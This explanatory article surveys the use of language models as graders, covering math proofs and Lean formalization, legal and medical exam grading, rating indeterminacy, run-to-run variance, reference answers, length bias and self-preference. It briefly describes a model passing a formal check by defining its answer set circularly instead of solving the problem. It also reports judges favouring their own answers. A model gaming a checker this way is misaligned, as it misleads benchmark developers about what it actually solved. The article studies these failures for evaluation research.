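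In the proof-based course, the language model instead graded too harshly. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of the solutions, while the graduate assistants and the model agreed on only 67%. When two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error, but when the model disagreed with them, it had often judged a real error more severely than they did. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* added its liberal grading policy because of similarly harsh deductions.

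A general instruction to be stricter would therefore improve some judges and make others worse. It is probably more useful for the marking scheme to specify how many marks to deduct for each likely error and whether the carried-forward rule applies.

### Proofs that a program can check

A benchmark can avoid many of these decisions by asking for proofs in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from the assumptions and from results already formally proved, so the writer cannot leave a step for the reader to fill in. Nobody has to decide whether the proof may cite a classical theorem, because the writer must prove any theorem that isn't in Lean's library. Grayzel points to AlphaProof, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean and has reached medal standard at the IMO.

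The proof checker Lean lets a writer mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder and check the rest, but someone must still decide how much partial credit to give.

It also cannot grade a proof in ordinary language until someone translates it. In 2025, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* called automatic translation brittle. Better models can fix that, but a capable translator may also repair the proof, as the judges studied by Naik and colleagues did. A successful check would then show that the theorem has a proof, but not that the original text contained one.

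People also have to decide whether the formal statement matches the question, because Lean checks only the formal version. Small differences can change the meaning. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so a statement about natural numbers can be true where the same statement about integers is false. If the formal assumptions contradict one another by mistake, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean accepts a worthless proof.

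Questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof need special care when they are formalized. One problem from the 2024 IMO asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. A formal version might ask the model to name a set of pairs and prove that it contains exactly the pairs with this property. The model could then define its set as "all pairs with this property", and Lean would accept the proof even though the model hasn't worked out which pairs those are. The benchmark's developers can prevent this by writing the answer, a = b = 1, into the formal statement, but then the model doesn't have to find it.

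## Questions on which qualified experts disagree

In law and medicine, two experts can read the same answer carefully and grade it differently, and there may be no fact that proves either wrong. Nagl's October 2026 survey of legal grading describes a mock exam for beginners in German law. Each script had 15 or 16 graders, who all had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

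When expert graders disagree with one another, no automatic judge can agree with all of them. Whether a disagreement with an expert counts against the judge depends partly on why the experts disagree.

### Three causes of disagreement

Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a grader misses a sentence or lets something irrelevant affect the grade. Nagl cites studies in which law grades rose with the length of the answer and the legibility of the handwriting. Researchers reviewed the largest gaps between professors' grades and a model's on final exams at US law schools, and found errors in both. Graders can usually correct such mistakes when they look again.

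Experts may also read the rubric differently, and clearer instructions can help. In a German mock exam in public law, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a grading scheme and 2.94 points with one. The two conditions had different graders, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference.

Examiners who understand both the answer and the rubric can still differ in their professional judgement. Two examiners may agree that an argument is thin but disagree about how many points it deserves. German law allows examiners to set their own standard for a task, provided they apply it equally to every script. A more detailed rubric could make these examiners agree, but its writers would have to choose one examiner's view over the other's.

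Averaging many grades gives a stable result without separating the three causes. In a 1968 study of 17 US law professors, also cited by Nagl, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. This is what the standard formula predicts. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Averaging cancels out careless mistakes, but it also blends opposing views into a grade that perhaps none of the experts would give.

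### An answer marked 1, 7 and 8

One answer from a mock Thai bar exam shows how this can happen. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council grade the same 15 answers. Every grader had the question, a reference answer and the Bar Council's official grading regulation.

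In the question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change. Before the Royal Gazette publishes it, two of the old directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. According to the reference answer, the seller can demand payment from the company. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code normally lets a company rely on a registered change of directors, but Section 1023/1 removes that defence against a seller who acted in good faith. A second part covers a purchase by the new directors, which also binds the company. Each part is worth five points.

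The candidate reached the right result on both parts. On the first, the candidate argued that the law protected the seller because outsiders could not be expected to know about an unpublished change. The candidate never mentioned Section 1023/1 in the answer.

| Grader | Mark out of 10 | Quality of reasoning that the mark implies |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable |
| Examiner B | 7 | Good |
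| Examiner C | 8 | Good |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Acceptable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Acceptable |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Acceptable |

Under the regulation, one mark covers both the result and the reasoning. An answer with the right result earns 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is unusable, 2 to 5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5 to 6 if acceptable, 7 to 8 if good and 9 to 10 if very good. The regulation does not define these terms or specify how many points to deduct for a missing section. Examiner A considered the omission decisive, while examiner B commented that the section was "implicit but not named". The three judges also noted the omission and lowered the mark by one category.

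Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat both the strict and the generous reading as legitimate, which may be too lenient toward examiner A. The missing section matters only for the first part of the question, and the regulation requires graders to assess each issue separately, so a candidate who earned nothing on the first part could still earn up to five points on the second. Examiner A's published comment does not explain why the second part earned so little, so some of the gap in scores may come from an oversight.

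The graders' descriptions of the answer are not entirely reliable either. In the published translation, the candidate cites only Section 66, about a company's purpose. Yet examiner A and Claude describe the answer as invoking Section 1023, and Gemini credits it with Sections 1022 and 1023. These descriptions may refer to rules the candidate used without citing them.

The examiners' average mark of 5.3 is close to the judges' 5.7, but no examiner gave a mark between 1 and 7, so comparing averages would hide the dispute.

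### How the judges handled the dispute

The same dispute arose over two other answers to this question. Examiner A scored the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C scored them between 6 and 8. These three answers account for most of the disagreement in the study. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. The examiners' alpha was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three disputed ones. For the three judges in the table, alpha was 0.77 on all 15 and 0.79 without those three.

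None of the 26 judges consistently marked as strictly as examiner A. On the disputed answers, 22 gave average marks of at least 5, close to or within the range of examiners B and C, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, with marks of 5.5, 1 and 0.5, but its marks on the other answers had little in common with A's.

Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts, which would reinforce this pattern. This method favours the majority view, so a judge that shared examiner A's view would look inaccurate. That is harmless if A was careless, but if A's reading is as legitimate as the others, the benchmark is scoring answers to an open legal question by the majority view of three people.

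The examiners had not discussed beforehand how to apply the regulation. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left this step out on purpose, to measure the disagreement that arises when a benchmark relies on experts who have not compared their standards. A short discussion might have settled how many marks to deduct for a missing section, in which case the disagreement was about how to read the rubric. Only a disagreement that remained after such a discussion would be clear evidence of different professional judgement.

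### Small average differences in German law

*BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, provides a larger comparison. To check the benchmark's judge (GPT-5.4-mini), Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) selected 45 solutions to 15 exam-style cases. People working without AI wrote a third of them, people using AI wrote another third, and AI systems wrote the rest. Three blind reviewers marked each solution out of 100, using the same rubric as the judge.

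The judge's average mark was 0.01 points below the reviewers' average, while the highest and lowest reviewer marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. These figures are not comparable, because marks that were too high and too low cancel out in the judge's average. The judge's mark for a solution differed from the mean of the three reviewers' marks by 10.8 points on average. With a pass mark of 50, an error of that size can easily turn a pass into a fail.

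Comparing the judge with a hypothetical fourth reviewer is more informative. If reviewers' marks follow a normal distribution, an average range of 23.9 points among three reviewers implies a standard deviation of about 14. A fourth reviewer would then differ from the mean of the other three by about 13 points on average. By this rough estimate, the judge was at least as close to that mean as another expert would have been.

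The person who wrote each case also marked the solutions, and Nagl and colleagues used these marks as the reference in a replacement test, which measures whether the judge comes as close to the reference as human reviewers do. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, where it did at least as well as three of the five reviewers, but failed on model-written solutions, where it did not match any of them.

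The judge's failure on model-written answers is more relevant to AI benchmarks than its pass on human-written ones, because benchmarks grade model-written answers. Its correlation with the average reviewer was also lower on model-written answers (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76). By contrast, judges in the high-school mathematics study by Mao and colleagues did better on model-written answers, so a judge tested on one kind of writer may not perform equally well on another.

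Neither result is conclusive. Each reviewer contributed only 7 to 21 solutions to the test, while its designers recommend 50 to 100. The judge gets credit only when the data show clearly enough that it can match a reviewer, so even a good judge can score zero on a small sample. The case author is also an unusual standard of comparison, because someone with a particular solution in mind may grade other approaches more harshly. Nagl and colleagues found that the judge and the reviewers disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different approach from the reference solution.

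### The same mark for different reasons

Nagl, who also led the BenGER study, argues in the survey that agreement with experts is not enough. Researchers who build automatic graders usually treat the expert's grade as a number to predict. Under examination law, an examiner applies a stated standard to an answer that may legitimately differ from the reference, and must be able to justify the grade.

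Graders can give the same mark for conflicting reasons. Examiner B gave 4 points to another answer from the Thai exam, about who must pay a partnership's debts, for good reasoning that led to a wrong result. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave it 4 points, but for a right result with only somewhat acceptable reasoning. An agreement statistic would count these marks as a perfect match, although at least one grader must be wrong about the result.

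German law also forbids examiners from marking an unexpected but defensible result wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and gives weighty reasons, though a weak argument can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or on errors that carry forward into later steps. An automatic judge can therefore have a high published agreement figure while its treatment of these answers remains unknown.

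A judge model can also give high marks to an answer with a serious mistake. In a Polish study, a judge model graded three AI-written legal judgments from an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with marks from 8 to 37. Averaging the two sets of marks would not be a sensible compromise, because the errors were serious enough to decide the outcome.

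Nagl proposes that an automatic judge quote the passage that earns each point, and that a program check whether the quotation appears in the answer. Under this rule, the judge would have had to quote text to support its claim that the Thai candidate cited Sections 1022 and 1023. The check can't show whether the passage deserves the points, so Nagl leaves that decision to the examiner. For benchmarks, where nobody's qualification is at stake, he already considers the use of a judge with an expert-written rubric well supported if researchers have validated it against legal experts.

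Experts who disagree about marks may still agree about which answer is better. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising lawyers assessed answers written at three levels of quality. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. The experiment may exaggerate the advantage of pairwise comparison because the researchers produced the levels by prompting, which made an answer better or worse in every respect at once. A real answer may argue better than another but miss an issue. A preference alone also leaves out the reasons for it and can't establish whether either answer is good enough to pass.

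### Yes-or-no criteria in medicine

Medical benchmarks often try to reduce disagreement by dividing a grade into many yes-or-no decisions. Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) checked GPT-5, the judge in the pancreatic cancer benchmark *PanCanBench*, by independently applying 424 criteria to answers to 40 questions.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fellow with the other | 0.518 | 0.855 |
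| Judge with each fellow, averaged | 0.528 | 0.838 |

F1 here combines the share of one grader's positive verdicts that the other also gave with the share of the other's that the first gave. The judge agreed with individual fellows about as well as the fellows agreed with each other. This comparison is fair because it compares the judge with one person at a time. Matching a panel's majority is usually easier, since a majority vote removes some individual errors.

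The fellows agreed with each other only moderately, even though they just had to decide whether an answer met each criterion. If both passed the same share of criteria, the two statistics imply that they gave the same verdict on about 80% of them. *PanCanBench* does not report why they differed on the rest, so readers cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from careless mistakes and how much from differences of interpretation or medical judgement. With only two experts, readers also cannot tell whether one of them graded unusually.

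Fellows made much of the medical judgement in the benchmark while preparing the rubrics, before anyone graded an answer. In one question, a patient's relative asks how a family should decide whether to stop treatment and focus on quality of life, and doctors may differ on what a good reply must include. For each question, two fellows wrote separate rubrics, an AI model merged them, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth. The graders then only had to apply the finished rubric.

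The choice of criteria can change scores substantially. When GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the same guidelines and sample responses, scores were 17.9 points higher on average, though the models ranked in broadly the same order. Good agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion therefore doesn't show that experts would agree on the score it deserves.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, also uses rubrics written by health professionals. Nagl reports that on its 34 consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Consensus criteria are probably easier to agree on than criteria one doctor writes for one conversation, so this result may not hold for HealthBench's other criteria.

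### Marking every defensible grade

Most studies ask each expert for a single grade, even if the expert considers several grades defensible. Examiner A would have recorded the same 1 for the Thai answer whether they thought 1 was the only possible mark or thought 1 and 7 were both defensible but 1 was slightly better.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one grade for the same answer is defensible. This can happen because the grader lacks context or because the instructions do not fully define the quality being graded. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking experts and automatic judges for a response set, which contains every grade that could reasonably apply.

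Single grades lose information that no later analysis can fully recover. Suppose experts must pass or fail an answer. A share a of them consider only a pass defensible, a share b only a fail, and a share c either. If a fraction f of the last group choose a pass when they have to pick one grade, then

share of passes = a + f × c.

Many different mixes of expert opinion can produce the same pass rate. If half of the experts pass an answer, it may be that half think only a pass is defensible and the other half think only a fail is. Or every expert may find both grades defensible, and half of them happen to choose a pass.

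This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. In the following invented example, each judge's percentages come from asking it about the same answer many times.

| | Only a pass | Only a fail | Either | Passes when forced to choose | Would accept a pass | Would accept a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge X | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
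| Judge Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Judge X and the experts agree on which grades are defensible, but when both are, X gives a pass and the experts give a fail. Judge Y never rates both grades as defensible. When only one grade is allowed, Y matches the experts perfectly and X looks too lenient. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the last two columns and average the squared differences over all answers. For this answer, the squared differences add up to 0 for X and (0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for Y, so X is the better judge.

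Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced single grades performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Performance was measured by how well a judge matched human raters' decisions about which outputs to filter out, or how well it estimated how common a quality was. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on the toxicity task when forced single grades were used, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

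The 31% loss is the largest that Guerdan and colleagues found, and it depends on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only forced single grades, so the researchers had to model the response sets. They varied how often a rater who had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When this was rare, the best single-grade measure did almost as well as response sets. The gap grew once the probability exceeded roughly 20% to 30%. None of the tasks involved law or medicine, and nobody has established how often examiners or doctors would accept a second grade.

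Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling graders, where possible, what to do when several grades seem right, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets, which may take experts more time. Researchers who already have single grades can collect both single grades and response sets for a small sample, then estimate the remaining response sets. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of grade worked almost as well as complete response sets.

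The method requires a fixed list of options, so it would suit the categories in the Thai regulation or a medical criterion that an answer either meets or does not, but it doesn't apply directly to BenGER's 100-point scale. A benchmark must also decide how to score an answer when both a pass and a fail are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues leave this choice to the person using the judge, since someone who filters harmful content may want to remove anything harmful on one reasonable reading. A benchmark developer could calculate the score twice, counting all answers with two defensible grades first as passes and then as fails, and check whether the ranking changes.

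## How the judge model itself changes the grade

A benchmark developer chooses which model acts as the judge, how to word its instructions, how many times to run it, and whether it grades an answer all at once or piece by piece. Each of these choices can change the same answer's grade, though some matter much more than others.

### Running the same judge again

A judge may grade the same answer differently on a second run. Lin measured this on his Taiwanese exam questions by having six judges grade every answer three times. The repeated grades were identical in 73% of cases, and the spread between runs (standard deviation) was 5% of full marks. More reasoning made the judges more consistent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the spread fell from 8% at low reasoning effort to 3.8% at high effort.

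Variation of this size matters more for a single answer than for a benchmark score, where it largely averages out. Averaging three runs left all of Lin's main results unchanged. But in three of 288 gradings, a judge gave zero to the official answer, which it gave full marks on the other two runs.

Steady grades can also be uninformative. The judges varied least, by 1.9%, on questions for which the examiners had published no criteria. Most of these were writing tasks, and the judges gave nearly every answer about 85%. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google advises developers to treat large swings between runs as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. Haas and colleagues used the same idea to find doubtful answers in SimpleQA. But steady grades don't show that a rubric is clear, because a judge that gives every answer 85% would be steady with any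 rubric.

### Rewording the prompt and replacing the model

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning seems to matter little. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of its grading experiments with reworded instructions and found no meaningful change in how well the judges agreed with experts, though taking the majority of five runs for each verdict would hide some small effects. Changing the grading standard in the prompt can change the grades, as when the demand for step-by-step checking made GPT-5.2 reject many correct proofs.

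The choice of model also matters little when the judge has a definite answer to compare with. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Grok 4.3 graded the responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded 2,750 of them, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of those. On Lin's exam questions, replacing the two most expensive of the six judges with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by 1.9% of full marks on average, and by 16.7% at most.

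The choice of judge model matters more when the judge has to supply more of the grading standard itself. In the video study by Piercy and colleagues, the judges had to decide how close an answer came to the correct option, and switching judges changed one model's score by 7.6 points.

### Grading turn by turn or all at once

Changing the grading procedure can affect the grade more than changing the model. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a chat-based exam run in an 11-student AI literacy course at the University of Illinois. One AI agent interviews the student while a second, hidden agent, the evaluator, updates its grades after every message and advises the interviewer on what to ask next. The final grade is Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory.

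Students earn full credit only for what they contribute without detailed prompting. One criterion is to describe the set-up of the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a human and a machine. A student who describes this after a general question meets the criterion, while one who names the participants only when asked who takes part meets it partially.

After the course, Challen and Zilles had Claude Fable 5 regrade 40 finished conversations under the same rules. Its grades matched the originals in only 35% of cases but were within one level in 80%. Claude awarded two Excellents, down from the original evaluator's 20.

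The original evaluator was GPT-5.2, not Claude, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 regrade the finished conversations too. It matched Claude's grades in 65% of cases but its own original grades in only about a third. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, because it would raise about as many grades as it lowered, and the new grades were consistently harsher. The main difference was that the original evaluator built up its grade turn by turn, while the later judges read the whole transcript at once.

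Challen and Zilles think the turn-by-turn evaluator gave too much credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out of the student. To test this, they had a language model play a student who knows everything but offers only one fact per question. Under their rules, this student should get at most Satisfactory. The original system gave it Excellent, and a judge reading the whole transcript gave it Needs Improvement. The evaluator's advice to the interviewer had included terms from the reference material, and this helped the student.

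For the real conversations, it is less clear which grades were right. The two researchers independently graded ten of them and agreed on six. They were two levels apart on one conversation, partly because one researcher averaged the parts of the exam while the other followed the stated policy of using the weakest part. The two judges that read the finished transcripts agreed on seven of the same ten. The original grades fell within the range of the two researchers' grades, at the lenient end.

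This problem does not affect most benchmark judges, because they read a finished answer. It could affect judges that follow a long conversation or task as it unfolds, especially if they also influence what happens next.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out whether a response is correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested how well judges do this on questions they cannot answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the existing reference answers to these, and the researchers corrected 15 that they found to be wrong or badly reasoned.

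Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and the graders for the finance questions were financial professionals. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because the graders had also graded the judges' own answers, the researchers could tell which questions each judge had answered correctly.

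The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Judge had answered correctly: expert reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Judge had answered wrongly: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
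| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they had answered wrongly themselves, the judges without a reference did little better than chance. An expert reference raised their agreement with the experts to a kappa between 0.56 and 0.81. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts better with the reference than GPT-4o did without one.

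Asking the judge to write its own reference answer first does not solve the problem. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.13 with its own answer as the reference, about the same as with no reference. When GPT-4o used its own answer to choose the correct one of two responses, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

The researchers also gave the judges references that people had edited to contain a mistake, and references from other questions. They ran this comparison on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and pooled the results of all five judges.

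| Reference given to the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Belonging to another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none, mainly because it led judges to reject correct responses. In some cases, though, a judge identified the mistake and passed a correct response anyway. An irrelevant reference did no harm overall, presumably because judges could detect that it didn't fit.

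Benchmark developers can save experts time by having them check model-written references instead of writing new ones. The errors in MT-Bench's references show that this check is necessary.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones can answer many more questions, but the problem remains wherever a benchmark is hard enough to challenge the judge. Lin found signs of it in 2026 when he removed the official answer key from his exam questions. The judges separated good answers from weaker ones as well as before on one mathematics and one civics question that they could solve without the key, but on questions they could check only against the key, the spread between the scores of different answers fell to about a third of its former size.

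### Longer answers

Judges often give longer answers higher marks, but a longer answer may also be more complete. In Lin's study, the typical correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, yet the two models' average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for covering more of the rubric, not for their length.

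That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The averages would also be nearly equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse but got slightly higher grades for their length. Lin had no human grades that could rule this out.

A more direct test is to lengthen an answer with filler, or shorten it by cutting useful content, and see how the grade changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this and found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded more complete answers. A developer therefore can't correct for length by subtracting the same amount from every judge's grades.

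Judges also seem to rely on length more than people do when rating wordiness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People presumably distinguish a long answer from a wordy one. A judge and an expert could therefore apply a rubric criterion such as "is not too wordy" differently.

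### Judges grading their own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of a related model. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference in stronger models was justified. Harmful preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had trouble answering.

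Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Self-preference is

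(share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (baseline).

The baseline comes from pairs of answers by other models. The researchers designate one answer in each pair and count how often the judge picks it both times.

| Judge | Picks own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 |
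| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Better models were not reliably fairer. A score near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never made the same choice after the order of the answers changed, and when one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time.

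The baseline cannot remove the effect of general style preferences, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Each answer in the baseline pairs takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice when the order of the answers is swapped. A judge that favors bulleted lists, and also writes them, would therefore still show self-preference. The effect for someone using the judge is much the same, but the preference is for lists and would also benefit any other model that writes them.

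A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one with a probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than when the wrong answer came from another model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was lower when the wrong answer was its own.

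Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies and found that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant in about half of the experiments. Most of the judges were small models or are now old.

Newer judges do favour their own answers in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced this preference, so it doesn't depend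 on being told who the author is.

The comparison uses the same answer throughout, so answer quality cannot explain the result. One possible explanation is that a model treats the same claims as true when it answers and when it judges. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy may state this in its answer and later mark the claim correct as a judge, even without identifying the answer as its own.

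### Self-preference when the judge has a rubric

Ansari and colleagues found self-preference with and without a rubric. But under their rubric, the judge scored broad qualities such as accuracy and usefulness from 0 to 5, so it still had to decide what a correct answer was.

Lin's judges had official answers for most questions and showed no such bias. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 of full marks and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The Sonnet judges' scores for the two models differed by only 0.003. However, the average scores were fairly close to full marks, which left limited room for a judge to favour either model, and the study covered only one model from each company.

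Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for the bias under criteria that a program can check. They took the answers that truly failed a criterion and counted how often each judge passed them by mistake. Their measure is

(judge's rate of wrongly passing its own answers) / (its rate for unrelated models' answers),

so 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The larger of those two was Qwen 3 235B, at 1.30.

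On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the judges decided whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that rarely passes other models' faulty code can have a high ratio even if it makes few mistakes on its own code. The ratio stayed well above 1 at most difficulty levels, so hard questions alone don't explain it. When judging, GPT-5 may have repeated the reasoning mistake that produced the faulty code.

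The bias can also affect scores on rubrics that call for judgement. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher, out of 100, than its usual leniency would predict, while the two Llama 4 judges were less likely to pass their own failures than other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues had no expert grades for this comparison and used the majority verdict of five models as the standard.

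Krumdick and colleagues compared judges with and without a reference answer on the same questions. On average, the judges wrongly passed their own responses more often than other models' responses, whatever reference they had. The gap was widest when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference, and an expert reference narrowed it. This fits both Lin's result and Ansari's. A correct reference limits how far a judge can rely on its own judgment much more than a list of desirable qualities does.

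Judging each criterion separately is a less dependable remedy. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. According to Lagonsin, Google also recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the marks for accuracy. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. Comparing two answers directly produced much more self-preference than either method.

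### Sending disputed answers to a person

A developer can run a judge several times, or run several judges, and send an answer to a person when the grades disagree. This method, called deferral, has a trade-off between accuracy (the share of automatic grades that are right) and coverage (the share of answers graded without a person).

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on SciEntsBank, a set of students' short answers to science questions, graded by humans. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times using the question, a reference answer and a rubric. The researchers kept the most common grade only if a required share of the runs agreed on it, and they varied that share from 55% (at least six runs) to 95% (all ten).

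| Grading scheme | Required agreement | Coverage | Accuracy on the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two grades | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five grades | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five grades | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Deferring answers to a person helps, but not much. With two grades, the stricter rule sends another 12.6% of all answers to a person. Based on the figures, the judge appears to have graded about half of these correctly, so the person would spend about half the extra time confirming correct grades. With five grades, people would have to grade nearly half of the answers, and more than a third of the automatic grades would still be wrong.

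Even when all ten runs agreed on one of two grades, 18.9% of the grades differed from the human grades. Some of the human grades may be mistaken, but probably not enough to explain a figure this large. As with SimpleQA, repeated grading doesn't reveal the mistakes a judge makes every time.

Using different models as judges should catch more errors, as long as the models make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pass-or-fail grades. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of answers and are both wrong on about 1% of those. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90% of answers but are both wrong on almost 6% of those. The second pair's higher agreement makes it look more reliable, even though more of the grades it agrees on are wrong.

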